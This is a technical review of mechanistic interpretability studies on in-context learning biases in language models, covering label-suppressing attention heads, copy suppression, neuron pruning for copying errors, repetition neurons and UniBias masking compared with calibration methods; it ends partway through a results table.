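The effect on the choice between labels depends on the order of the demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has six "foo" and six "bar" demonstrations, all equally good matches, and the attention scores rise evenly by a total of 0.85 from the first demonstration to the last. If the labels alternate and "bar" comes last, each "bar" scores only 0.08 higher than the "foo" before it, and "bar" gets 52% of the attention to labels. If all six "foo" demonstrations come first, each "bar" scores 0.46 higher than the corresponding "foo", and "bar" gets 61%.

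This gradient is large compared with a typical reader's preference for the matching class, which is only 0.2 to 0.4 nats according to Gao and Gao. With a preference of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.7, a reader would slightly favour the wrong label when all the matching demonstrations come first. The sharpest readers are more reliable and give 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention to the matching labels.

### Heads that write against the latest label

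Twenty-four suppressing heads in layers 22–34, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract the readers. The table shows how the average margin changed when Gao and Gao removed each group and ran the model on prompts with twelve demonstrations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Heads removed | Change in margin (nats) | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.74 (−0.95 to −0.55) | +0.02 |
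| Qwen3-4B | 24 suppressing heads | +1.39 (+0.88 to +1.88) | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.56 (−1.01 to −0.12) | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 suppressing heads | +1.90 (+1.12 to +2.67) | +0.12 |

In Qwen3-4B, the margin averaged about 0.7 nats with the model intact. Removing the readers erased it, and removing the suppressing heads roughly tripled it. But without the suppressing heads, Qwen3-4B gave a higher probability to whichever label came last, so the larger average margin doesn't show that these heads are harmful.

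#### Average margin and order bias

The average margin and the order bias can grow together. Let $a$ be the average push towards the correct label and $r$ the push towards the last label. The margin is $a + r$ when the last label is correct and $a - r$ when it is wrong. If both cases are equally common, the average margin is $a$, however large $r$ is.

The numbers below are invented, apart from averages chosen to be close to those in Qwen3-4B.

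| | Last label correct | Last label wrong | Average ($a$) | Order bias ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads removed | +3.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Intact model | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

In this example, the suppressing heads contribute −2.3 nats when the last label is correct and −0.3 when it is wrong. Half the sum, −1.3, is a general push against the correct answer, and half the difference, −1.0, cancels the recency bias. Heads that only opposed the last label would leave the average margin unchanged, so the measured increase of 1.39 nats suggests that the real heads also push against the correct answer as well as opposing the last label.

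With $r = 1.0$, a query whose evidence is 1.5 nats weaker than average has a margin of −0.5 when the wrong label comes last, so the model gets it wrong. A larger average margin therefore does not guarantee more correct answers. Testing whether removing the heads helps would require the accuracy for prompts ending in each label, but Gao and Gao report margins.

They also observe that reordering the demonstrations does not change the intact model's average margin. This is weak evidence that the model is neutral about order, because $r$ cancels from the average whenever both endings are equally common. Their better evidence is a plot of the margin against the position of the last matching demonstration, with and without the suppressing heads.

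Even if the intact model has no overall preference for late labels, order still affects individual prompts. On half of them, reordering changed the margin by more than a nat, which is more than the average margin. Gao and Gao report that the order effect changes sign between six and twelve demonstrations in both Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, so a correction fitted for one number of demonstrations could make the bias worse for another.

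### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Heads that lower the logit of a likely answer also occur outside few-shot prompts. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

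Copy suppression therefore needs an earlier prediction of a word already in the text. To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowered that same token's logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

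The head's weights support the same explanation. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The head therefore probably has not learned a rule about particular words.

Suppressing heads of this kind can look harmful on a narrow task. When GPT-2 Small has to complete "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with the other person's name, copying heads promote the correct name and suppressing heads lower its score. Removing the suppressing heads would raise the correct name's margin. On web text, however, head 7 lowers the model's average loss, partly because many copied predictions are wrong. Removing its direct effect raises the model's confidence enough to change its calibration. The published description of this change is confusing, because McDougall and colleagues find that the head reduces overconfidence but also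 write that removing it makes the model underconfident.

#### Could copy suppression cancel recency bias?

A copy-suppressing head could oppose recency bias without any preference for late positions. If the readers copy more of the last label, the model predicts that label more strongly, and the head then suppresses it more.

But suppressing each label in proportion to its prediction would not make the model neutral. Suppose the margins without suppression are +3.0 when the last label is correct and −1.0 when it is wrong. Cutting both to a third gives +1.0 and −0.33, so the model still answers with the last label in both cases. To cancel the bias, the heads must suppress the recent label more than proportionally. This might happen if they attend more to late positions, or if the softmax makes attention rise steeply as a prediction gets stronger.

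Gao and Gao compare their suppressing heads to copy suppression but do not test whether the heads respond to the current prediction. Patching the readers' output to favour an early label, while keeping the order of the prompt the same, could test this. Copy-suppressing heads should then write against the early label, while heads that track position should still write against the last one.

### Weak heads that matter as a group

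In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 24 suppressing heads together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, but removing any single head in the upper 12 layers changed it by no more than about 0.12. For 271 of the 288 heads in those layers, the change was 0.03 or less. Someone who removed only one head at a time could easily conclude that suppression is unimportant in this model.

Gao and Gao explain the large groups by a limit on what one head can write. A head's direct contribution $c_i$ to the margin satisfies

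$$|c_i| \leq \frac{m_i\,\lVert W_O W_V\,\Delta x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho},$$

where $m_i$ is its attention to the labels and $\Delta x$ is the difference between the vectors at the two labels. As before, $w$ is the difference between the labels' output directions and $\rho$ is the size of the final vector. In Qwen3-4B, no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. Gao and Gao conclude that a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But 1.3 nats is how far the margin moves when the query changes class. The average margin on those prompts is 0.68, which needs only four. In practice the work is spread more widely, and 14 heads account for half of the 1.3-nat change.

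The bound also covers only direct contributions, and most of the readers' effect passes through later components. Weak output is only part of the reason for having many readers. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers, the margin fell by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the drop to 0.46 nats, but multiplying it by eight made the drop larger again. The missing readers must have carried information that the other three did not.

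Copy suppression may also explain why a single suppressing head can seem unimportant. If that head stops working, the model still predicts the repeated token strongly, so the next suppressing head has more to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found this kind of compensation between two heads in GPT-2 Small. On the task with names, these two heads also accounted for 39% of the compensation after the researchers removed the main copying heads, because less copying was left to suppress.

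Liu found a similar spread among heads that promote the labels in the prompt instead of suppressing them. Patching the most effective head recovered only 16.7% of the effect, and the heads that could produce part of the effect were not necessary for it. Label preferences are more concentrated in some cases, such as SmolLM3-3B, where three heads carry most of the order effect.

These results complicate any repair that switches off heads whose outputs are skewed toward particular labels, as UniBias does. A head that pushes predictions toward the first label may be offsetting another that pushes them toward the last, so switching it off could make the bias worse.

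### Late MLP layers and the "most frequent" label

Gao and Gao say that the final MLP layers favour the label "seen most often". If so, these layers would contribute to majority-label bias. However, all their prompt sets have equal numbers of demonstrations for each class, so the experiments cannot test this claim.

The claim seems to rest on the MLP layers opposing the rest of the model. With twelve demonstrations, they contributed −0.11 nats to the correct label's margin. Changing the query to the other class lowered the original label's total margin by 1.33 nats but raised the MLP contribution by 0.25, to about +0.14, even though that label was now wrong.

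In the earlier split $b + d(q)$, $b$ is half the sum of these two contributions, or 0.015, and the size of $d(q)$ is half their difference, or 0.125. Almost all of the average effect is therefore a response to the query, and it goes against the correct answer. A fixed preference for one label would not change when only the query changes. Individual prompts could still have such a preference, because preferences for "foo" and "bar" cancel in the average when each label is correct equally often.

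Gao and Gao patched the two heads that encode the query's class, which moved the margin by −0.53 nats. When they held the late MLP layers at their original outputs, the effect grew to −0.66 nats. The MLP layers had therefore been weakening the change, which further supports the interpretation that they suppress the current answer.

One could test for majority-label bias by comparing prompts with eight "foo" and four "bar" demonstrations to prompts with the numbers reversed, always subtracting the labels' scores in the same order. If the MLP layers favour the majority, their contribution should shift toward the more frequent label even when the query stays the same. The last label would have to be "foo" equally often in both sets, or the comparison would also pick up recency bias.

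### Model size

Gao and Gao also removed heads one at a time from the upper layers of four Qwen3 base models. When the 95% interval excluded zero, they counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the average margin and as a suppressing head if removing it raised the margin. The sums add the heads' separate effects, in nats.

| Model size | Heads tested | Readers | Sum | Suppressing heads | Sum |
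|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 288 | 70 | −2.08 | 13 | +0.82 |
| 1.7B | 288 | 48 | −2.60 | 13 | +1.21 |
| 4B | 640 | 89 | −4.69 | 56 | +3.76 |
| 8B | 640 | 103 | −5.94 | 32 | +3.27 |

The raw counts exaggerate the growth in suppression because the larger models had more heads to test. Suppressing heads make up 4.5% of the tested heads at 0.6B, 8.8% at 4B and 5.0% at 8B. Some may also be false positives. If no head had any effect, about 7 of 288 or 16 of 640 would qualify by chance. Chance would not explain the large sums at 4B and 8B, however.

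The table counts a head if it lowers the average margin, whether or not it writes against the latest label. It therefore shows that heads opposing the correct answer exist at every size, but not that they reduce recency bias at every size. The same is true of the Llama-3.2-3B result.

#### Suppressing the meaning of label words

The four models also classified sentences with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then with these labels exchanged. Half the sum of the two margins measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half their difference measures the effect of word meaning. At 0.6B, the two effects were almost equal (1.07 and 1.10 nats), so they nearly cancelled when the labels were exchanged. At 8B, the demonstrations contributed 3.90 nats and word meaning 2.85, so the model favoured the answer that the demonstrations supported even with the labels exchanged.

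The number of heads that reduce the influence of word meaning rose from 23 in the 0.6B model to 74 in the 8B model, and their summed effect rose from 1.73 to 4.03 nats. Gao and Gao link this growth to larger models' greater tendency to follow exchanged labels. But the reader heads' summed effect also rises with each increase in model size, so four models from one family cannot show how much each group contributes.

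This influence of word meaning differs from label-name bias because it depends on the query. It favours "animal" when the query is about an animal and "food" when it is about food, whereas a label-name bias would favour the same word for both. Heads that suppress the influence of word meaning would not necessarily reduce label-name bias.

### Instruction tuning, fine-tuning and the origin of suppression

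In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, both parts of the margin were roughly 2.5 times as large as in the base model. The heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model still preserved 79% of the part that follows the demonstrations when the outputs of almost all other heads were replaced.

Gao and Gao conclude that instruction tuning also strengthened suppression. In the tuned model, removing a group of middle-layer heads outside this set raised the influence of word meaning by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model. But this difference is again a factor of about 2.5, so suppression may have grown only by the same factor as everything else. They did not test whether order affects the tuned model differently.

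In their most direct test of where suppression comes from, the researchers predicted that training on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the suppressing heads, because recency bias harms predictions on those prompts. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few, using 400 steps of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. The results did not support the prediction. Removing the suppressing heads after fine-tuning raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-demonstration version and 1.44 in the few-demonstration version, close to the original 1.39. In both versions, removing the readers did about three times as much damage as before fine-tuning.

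The experiment shows that this much training did not change the heads' effect on the average margin. It is weaker evidence about their effect on order sensitivity, which could change while the average stays the same. Training on a set that rewards ignoring order might also take more than 400 steps to alter heads that formed during pretraining.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppressing heads may form to limit overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier layers. A third possibility is that the heads counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens. This cannot be the full explanation, because the researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. None of these explanations requires few-shot prompts in the training text, so the suppression of recent labels could be a side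 effect of a more general mechanism.

In OLMo-2, another model family, copying develops before matching. Both the 1B and 7B models copied repeated labels at the earliest training checkpoint that Gao and Gao tested. Only the 7B model learned to choose labels by class, and it did so later, by 630 billion training tokens. A model that copies without matching should be especially prone to majority-label and recency bias, but Gao and Gao did not measure these biases or when suppression appears.

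### Conflicting demonstrations

If the model weighted every demonstration equally, one wrong example among several correct ones should rarely decide the answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this with hidden arithmetic operations. In one prompt, three demonstrations show that "?" means addition, but a fourth gives 5 as the answer to "7 ? 2", which fits subtraction. The model must then solve "6 ? 3". In a second task, the model had to give the meanings of invented words.

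One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 in one arithmetic condition. Accuracy fell even when the other seven demonstrations were correct. When the wrong demonstration changed a correct answer to an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B used the wrong operation in 81% of cases. This is the reverse of majority-label bias, because a single example outweighs most of the prompt. The wrong demonstration's influence also depended on its position.

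Gao and Gao created a similar conflict by changing the class of one demonstration's sentence but keeping its label. In prompts with six demonstrations, the effect on the margin varied greatly between models, from −2.87 nats in Qwen3-4B to −0.33 in SmolLM3-3B and −0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B. They suggest that their suppressing heads determine which of two recent labels prevails, but they did not remove those heads when running prompts with a conflict.

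Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of heads in such prompts. Vulnerability heads attend strongly to one demonstration and change their output a lot when that demonstration is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, reduce their direct support for the correct operation when a wrong demonstration appears. They found the second kind by projecting head outputs instead of patching. Patching correct activations into an early head may remove the conflict before it reaches later layers, which would make the head seem responsible for resolving a conflict that it had only passed on.

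Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B improved accuracy by 11.1% relative to the unmodified model, but removing five had no effect. In Qwen3-4B, the improvement never exceeded 2% for either kind of head. Removing random heads usually reduced accuracy by a few percent, so the chosen heads differ from others. However, the benefit depends strongly on the model and the number of heads removed.

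Part of the arithmetic result carried over to the task with invented words. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads and 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Removing susceptible heads chosen on the word task improved arithmetic accuracy by an average of 3.8% across the models. The vulnerability heads, which determine which demonstration has too much influence, seem to be more task-specific than the susceptible heads, which later act on it.

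Removing vulnerability heads also made the accuracy loss more even across positions. Its variance fell by 12% to 23%, which is a fall of only 6% to 12% in standard deviation. Jiao and colleagues report no comparison with removing random heads for this result. Their measure also treats excess influence from the first and last demonstrations alike, so the lower variance could reflect less recency bias or a weaker preference for early demonstrations.

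## Evidence from pruning neurons that copy answers

MLP neurons can also affect how readily a model repeats an answer from its prompt. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) used a vowel-counting task to find such neurons. Pruning them by permanently setting their weights to zero improved accuracy on many other few-shot tasks. An extended version (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) adds tests and more detail about the method.

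### Copying errors

Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the demonstrations' answers. One of their prompts gives the number of vowels in "New York" as 2 and in "Lyon" as 1, then asks about "Florida". The correct answer is 3, so an answer of 2 or 1 would be a copying error.

This definition depends only on the output, so it includes wrong guesses that match a demonstration by coincidence. The vowel counts ranged from 1 to 8. If the prompt shows two different wrong counts and the model picks at random among the seven wrong ones, 29% of its errors will be copying errors. With two demonstrations, the share in nine models ranged from 38% in OPT-1.3B to 78% in OPT-350M, and it was 50% in Llama-3 8B. These shares are all higher than random guessing would predict, but few words have seven or eight vowels, so a model that guesses common counts could also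 exceed 29% without copying.

A wrong answer is much less likely to match a demonstration's answer by chance when a task has many possible answers. If a demonstration gives "cats" as the plural of "cat" and the model then gives "cats" as the plural of "dog", it has almost certainly copied the demonstration's answer. Ali and colleagues report that most errors were copying errors when GPT-2 Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B formed plurals, formed "-ing" verbs or converted letters to lowercase.

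A model can copy an answer for different reasons. It might answer 2 for "Florida" because Florida resembles New York, or because it repeats an answer regardless of the query. Ali and colleagues' definition covers both behaviours, but *Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, measures them separately and calls the second one blind copying.

### How the method selects neurons

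The 2026 version gives the full procedure:

1. Create 400 vowel-counting prompts, each with two demonstrations that have different answers and a query whose answer differs from both.
2. Run the model on 300 of them and keep those on which it makes a copying error.
3. Score each neuron by how much it widens the gap between the probabilities of the copied and correct answers.
4. In one block at a time, set the highest-scoring 1% of neurons to zero, then 2%, and so on up to 10%.
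5. Choose the block and percentage that give the highest accuracy on the other 100 prompts.

Ali and colleagues list the pruning percentage they chose for ten models, and it ranges from 3% to 8%. In GPT-2 Small, they pruned 5% of the neurons in one of the 12 blocks, or about 0.4% of the model's MLP neurons.

#### Integrated gradients

The scores come from integrated gradients, a method that measures how much each input or internal value contributes to a model's output by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value. This avoids a problem with single gradients, which measure only the effect of a tiny change at the neuron's current value. A single gradient can be close to zero even if switching the neuron off would change the answer, for example when a probability is already near one.

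Ali and colleagues use a baseline of zero and 20 equal steps. If the neuron's actual value is $\hat m_j$, its score on one prompt is

$$\text{IG}_j = \sum_i \frac{\hat m_j}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\left.\frac{\partial \left|P(y_i)-P(\hat y)\right|}{\partial m_j}\right|_{m_j=\frac{r}{20}\hat m_j},$$

where $y_i$ are the demonstrations' answers and $\hat y$ is the correct answer. If the prompt has one demonstration and the neuron raises the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 as it goes from zero to its actual value, its score is about 0.3.

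This formula changes only one neuron at a time, so the score approximates the effect of zero-ablating that neuron alone and can miss neurons that matter only as a group.

#### Problems with the scores

The absolute value can hide a neuron's support for the correct answer. Suppose that for the input "Florida", the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 2, 0.1 to 1 and 0.3 to the correct answer, 3. Removing one neuron would lower the probability of 3 to 0.2 and leave the other two unchanged. The neuron therefore narrows the gap between 2 and 3 by 0.1, but it widens the gap between 1 and 3 by 0.1 because 3 is already more likely than 1. Its score is zero, even though its only effect is to raise the probability of the correct answer. Without the absolute value, the score would be −0.2.

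The normalisation step is a more serious problem. The formula in the 2026 version rescales each neuron's scores so that its lowest score on any prompt becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The average of the rescaled scores determines the neuron's rank. This discards the size and sign of a neuron's effect, as an example with two invented neurons illustrates.

| Neuron | Scores on four prompts | Average | Average after rescaling |
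|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.175 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | +0.15 | 0.375 |

Neuron A narrows the gap on every prompt, yet it ranks above neuron B, which widens it. The preprint does not specify the normalisation in this detail, so the experiments may have used a different version. In OPT-350M, pruning with normalisation raised accuracy on converting a letter to uppercase from 24% to 51% with one demonstration, while pruning without it raised accuracy only to 37%. If Ali and colleagues used the printed formula, about half of the gain depends on a step that ignores how strongly each neuron promotes copying.

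The location of the neurons also raises doubts about what they do. In three of the eight transformers listed, the chosen block was the first, where only one attention layer comes before the MLP. Induction heads in small models need two attention layers to copy an answer, so neurons this early are unlikely to hold the answer to be copied. Pruning them may instead change how the model represents words or digits, which could make later layers copy less.

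### Transfer to 18 other tasks

Ali and colleagues then tested each pruned model on 18 tasks without selecting new neurons. The tasks involved letters and lists, word forms, and facts such as capitals and currencies. The table shows some of the largest improvements, along with cases where accuracy stayed the same or fell. Accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Model | Task | Demonstrations | Intact | Pruned |
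|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Uppercase letter | 1 | 24% | 51% |
| OPT-1.3B | Lowercase letter | 2 | 24% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | Next letter | 2 | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-2 Small | Antonym | 1 | 6% | 19% |
| GPT-2 Small | Capital of a country | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| OPT-350M | Smallest number in a list | 4 | 44% | 41% |
| Bloom-560M | Continent of a place | 4 | 66% | 63% |

The uppercase result for OPT-350M is unusually large. With one demonstration, the model's average gain over the 18 tasks was about 4 percentage points, and the median was 2. The average gain was 7 points for tasks on letters and lists, 4 for word forms and 1 for facts, where copying less can't help if the model doesn't know the answer, such as the name of a capital city.

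Removing the same percentage of neurons at random left OPT-350M's uppercase accuracy at 23%, so the choice of neurons mattered. In GPT-2 Small, however, random pruning raised accuracy on the same task from 24% to 34%, while selective pruning raised it to 53%. This comparison covers only two tasks in three models.

Many of the largest gains came on tasks that the intact model could do with one more demonstration. Without pruning, GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the uppercase task rose from 24% with one demonstration to 96% with two, and OPT-1.3B's accuracy on the lowercase task rose from 24% with two to 76% with three. Pruning seems to help the model use an ability it already has here. Next-letter prediction in GPT-2 Small is an exception, because the pruned model did better with two demonstrations (55%) than the intact model did with four (46%). In tests with up to 64 demonstrations, pruning helped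 less as the number of demonstrations grew.

This could explain why suppressing copying did not help in *From Copying to Composition*, where a model had to combine two endings defined in the prompt. In one prompt, the correct form was "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gave "wug-or-um". The researchers trained ten copy-favouring heads in SmolLM2-360M to stop attending to the closest example's ending, but the model still never generated the correct form. If the model hadn't learned to combine the endings, reducing copying would not enable it to do so.

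#### Sentiment, object counting and side effects

Ali and colleagues also tested Llama-2 on SST-2 and SST-5, which has five sentiment labels, and Llama-3 8B on counting the objects in a sentence. They report that the pruned models were more accurate than the intact ones with one to four demonstrations. Pruning also outperformed an existing method that gives demonstrations different weights and another that searches for better instructions.

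In object counting with one demonstration, copying errors made up 10% of Llama-3's errors before pruning and 4% afterwards. With four demonstrations, the share fell from 24% to 15%. If the number of other errors had stayed the same, total errors would have fallen by about 6% and 11%, respectively. A larger reduction would have to come partly from fewer errors of other kinds.

Pruning had little effect on most other abilities. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 2% in most models but by 12% in Llama-3 8B. A pruned Llama-3.1 model retrieved information from long texts with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for the intact model. Llama-7B improved from 87% to 91% on tasks that required copying unstructured text exactly. The pruned neurons are therefore not necessary for copying in general, and the name "copying neurons" may be too broad.

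### Effects on task vectors

Ali and colleagues suggest that pruning helps models recognise the task. They tested this with task vectors, a method introduced by Hendel, Geva and Globerson. The method takes the vector at the last position of a few-shot prompt and inserts it into a run that contains a new query but no demonstrations. If the model then performs the task, the vector must carry information about the task.

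In OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M, vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy on forming plurals and naming capitals. This suggests that the benefit of pruning does not depend entirely on direct access to the demonstrations while the model answers the query.

But if the pruned model also processed the new query, it may have used the same information better rather than produced a better vector. Inserting vectors from the pruned model into the intact model, and vice versa, could distinguish these explanations. Even if the pruned model did produce a better vector, that would not show that the neurons had caused copying, because pruning neurons that interfere with task recognition in some other way could have the same effect.

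### Did the models improve because they copied less?

We cannot answer this question from the sentiment results. If an SST-2 prompt contains both "positive" and "negative", every wrong label appears in the prompt and so counts as copied, even if the model guesses at random or always answers "positive" because of label-name bias. If an SST-5 prompt contains four different labels, at least three of the four wrong ones are in the prompt. Higher accuracy on such prompts will therefore usually mean fewer errors that count as copying, whatever caused the improvement.

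The vowel-counting prompts have the opposite limitation, because the correct answer never appears in them. Choosing the block and percentage by accuracy on these prompts could favour any change that makes the model avoid answers it has just seen, which would hurt on tasks with few possible answers. Bloom-560M's accuracy on naming religions and continents with two to four demonstrations fell by 1 to 3 points in five of six cases and stayed the same in the other. But GPT-2 Small improved in all six cases, and the gains on SST-2 also suggest that the pruned models do more than avoid the answers in the prompt.

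#### Recency and label frequency

Ali and colleagues do not measure recency bias or majority-label bias in the preprint or in the main experiments of the 2026 version. They vary the number of demonstrations but do not report whether copied answers came from early or late demonstrations, or whether models preferred answers that appeared more often. The prompts they used to select neurons could not reveal majority-label bias, because no answer appears twice. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists copy bias separately from recency and majority-label bias.

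The scoring method can also miss neurons that cause recency bias. Suppose a neuron moves 0.1 of probability from the first demonstration's answer to the last one's, and both answers remain more likely than the correct one. The first answer's lead over the correct answer shrinks by 0.1 and the last answer's lead grows by 0.1, so the neuron's score is zero. A neuron that raises both copied answers equally gets a high score without favouring either position.

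Pruning might still reduce recency bias if the model relied less on the labels in its prompt. Reordering the demonstrations for both the pruned and the intact model would test this, and varying the label counts would test whether pruning reduces majority-label bias.

#### Other kinds of pruning

Pruning can improve few-shot accuracy even when it doesn't target copying. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains on SST-2 and SST-5 in three instruction-tuned models, and almost none from random pruning. *Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with Just SVD-Based Weight Pruning* reports that simplifying weight matrices can also help, especially in deep layers. Outperforming random pruning therefore doesn't show that a gain came from reduced copying, because pruning neurons chosen for another harmful effect might produce a similar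 gain.

In their one comparison of this kind, Ali and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the probability of the model's top answer instead of the gap between the copied and correct answers. With one demonstration, pruning the neurons this selected raised OPT-350M's accuracy on the uppercase task from 24% to only 30%, compared with 51% for the original method. On antonyms in GPT-2 Small, however, accuracy rose from 6% to 17%, close to the original method's 19%. The two methods probably select some of the same neurons, since the model's top answer is the copied one whenever it makes a copying error.

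### Results in Mamba, a model without attention

Pruning also improved Mamba, a state-space model that has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state it updates at each token. With one demonstration, Mamba-130M's accuracy rose from 9% to 73% on uppercase letters and from 39% to 72% on finding the first item in a list. Pruning did not change its accuracy on antonyms at any number of demonstrations. The larger Mamba-370M improved from 55% to 83% on uppercase letters.

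If these gains came from less copying, then copying errors can occur without attention heads, and explanations based only on attention do not cover every model. However, the tables of copying errors include only transformers, so Mamba's higher accuracy could have another cause.

The result also does not show that MLP neurons are the source of copying in transformers. They may only strengthen an answer that attention has already brought to the query. In Mamba, Ali and colleagues pruned the layer feeding the part of the block that moves information between positions. The pruned units may do work that attention heads do in a transformer, so they may not be comparable to MLP neurons.

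### Repetition neurons

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating their own text, and some neurons become more active when this happens. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, identified such neurons by collecting 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens after repetition began with the average over the 30 tokens before:

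$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}} .$$

The paper calls the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons. In every model, the last layer contained the most, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

An increase in these neurons' activation could be a result of repetition rather than its cause, so Hiraoka and Inui also changed the activations directly. Setting them to zero when repetition began removed the repetition from up to 25% of new texts, or 35% with the best settings. Raising them in ordinary text caused more repetition than raising the activations of random neurons, although that also caused a lot.

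In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Hiraoka, Inui and Nhi Hoai Doan tested whether repetition neurons affect few-shot classification. Llama-3.1-8B had to label inputs that followed a pattern as "Foo" and other inputs as "Bar". With ten demonstrations, setting 250 repetition neurons to zero in the late layers reduced accuracy on "Foo" inputs by 38 to 68 percentage points across five tasks. Setting 250 to zero in the middle layers reduced it by only 2 to 7 points.

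The researchers conclude that the late neurons help recognise patterns. But accuracy on "Bar" inputs generally improved, so pruning may also have given the model a preference for "Bar". Removing induction heads had a similar effect. On repeated letters with five demonstrations, accuracy fell by 64 points for "Foo" and rose by 37 for "Bar", so overall accuracy fell by only 14 points. "Foo" always meant that there was a pattern, so swapping the labels would help separate the two explanations.

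Late repetition neurons also seem useful for sentiment classification. On SST-2 with five demonstrations, setting them to zero lowered Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from 0.889 to 0.857, while removing random neurons from the same layers gave 0.901. Without demonstrations, removing the repetition neurons did not lower the score, so they may help the model use the demonstrations.

Ali and colleagues found the opposite effect on SST-2 when they pruned copying neurons from Llama-2. Copying neurons and repetition neurons may share few members, because copying neurons are identified by their effect on wrong answers and repetition neurons by their activity during repetition. Ali and colleagues list the pruned block for ten models, and it is never the last block, where repetition neurons are most common. Identifying both groups in the same model would show how much they overlap.

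## Evidence from masking biased components on benchmarks

UniBias targets label bias, whereas Ali and colleagues' pruning targets copying errors. In their 2024 experiments, Zhou and colleagues switched off all the heads and MLP vectors that UniBias selected, and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks rose. It is less clear whether the masked components had caused the bias, or whether the method works in newer models.

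### How UniBias builds a mask

Zhou and colleagues draw 20 labelled samples per class from each task's training data, or 40 for SST-2 and 120 for TREC, a dataset of questions with six answer types. The threshold search described earlier uses these samples to find the set of heads and MLP vectors whose removal best balances the average label logits.

The final mask sets the selected heads' outputs and the selected MLP vectors' coefficients to zero on every test query. Running the masked model takes no more computation than running the intact one. The search is specific to a prompt, and Zhou and colleagues leave a mask that works across prompts and tasks to future research, apart from one preliminary test.

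### Calibration as the alternative

Calibration leaves the model intact and corrects its output probabilities. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, replaces the query with a text that carries no information, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities. It then divides them out:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)},$$

where $x$ is the query and $C$ is the block of demonstrations. With two labels, this subtracts the margin on "N/A" from the margin on the query. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.69 and "negative" 0.31 on "N/A", the method subtracts 0.8 nats from every margin.

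The weak point is the choice of text. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its answers towards the positive class on sentiment tasks. Their own method, domain-context calibration, uses random words from the task's unlabelled texts and averages the probabilities over 20 such strings, each as long as a typical query. On three Twitter datasets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-J scored 50.8 with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration lowered this to 48.4, and domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2. (These are macro-F1 scores, which give each class equal weight.)

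Prototypical calibration fits clusters to the model's output probabilities on a larger set of texts and assigns each cluster to a label. Zhou and colleagues fitted it on 200 training samples per class because the original method uses test samples, which may not be available in practice.

They did not include batch calibration, which estimates the label preference from a batch of real queries and can do much better than the first two methods. In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025), a Qwen model averaged 49.8 over nine datasets without calibration, 54.6 with contextual calibration, 51.9 with domain-context calibration and 62.1 with batch calibration. But the ranking changes between datasets. On the news dataset AGNews, domain-context calibration scored 88.1 and batch calibration 69.0.

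### Accuracy on twelve datasets

Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested UniBias on 12 datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference, reasoning and word meaning. Each prompt had one demonstration per class, and they repeated every test with five sets of demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Intact | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | Prototypical calibration | UniBias |
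|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 67.07 | 68.49 | 68.70 | 66.81 | 70.46 |
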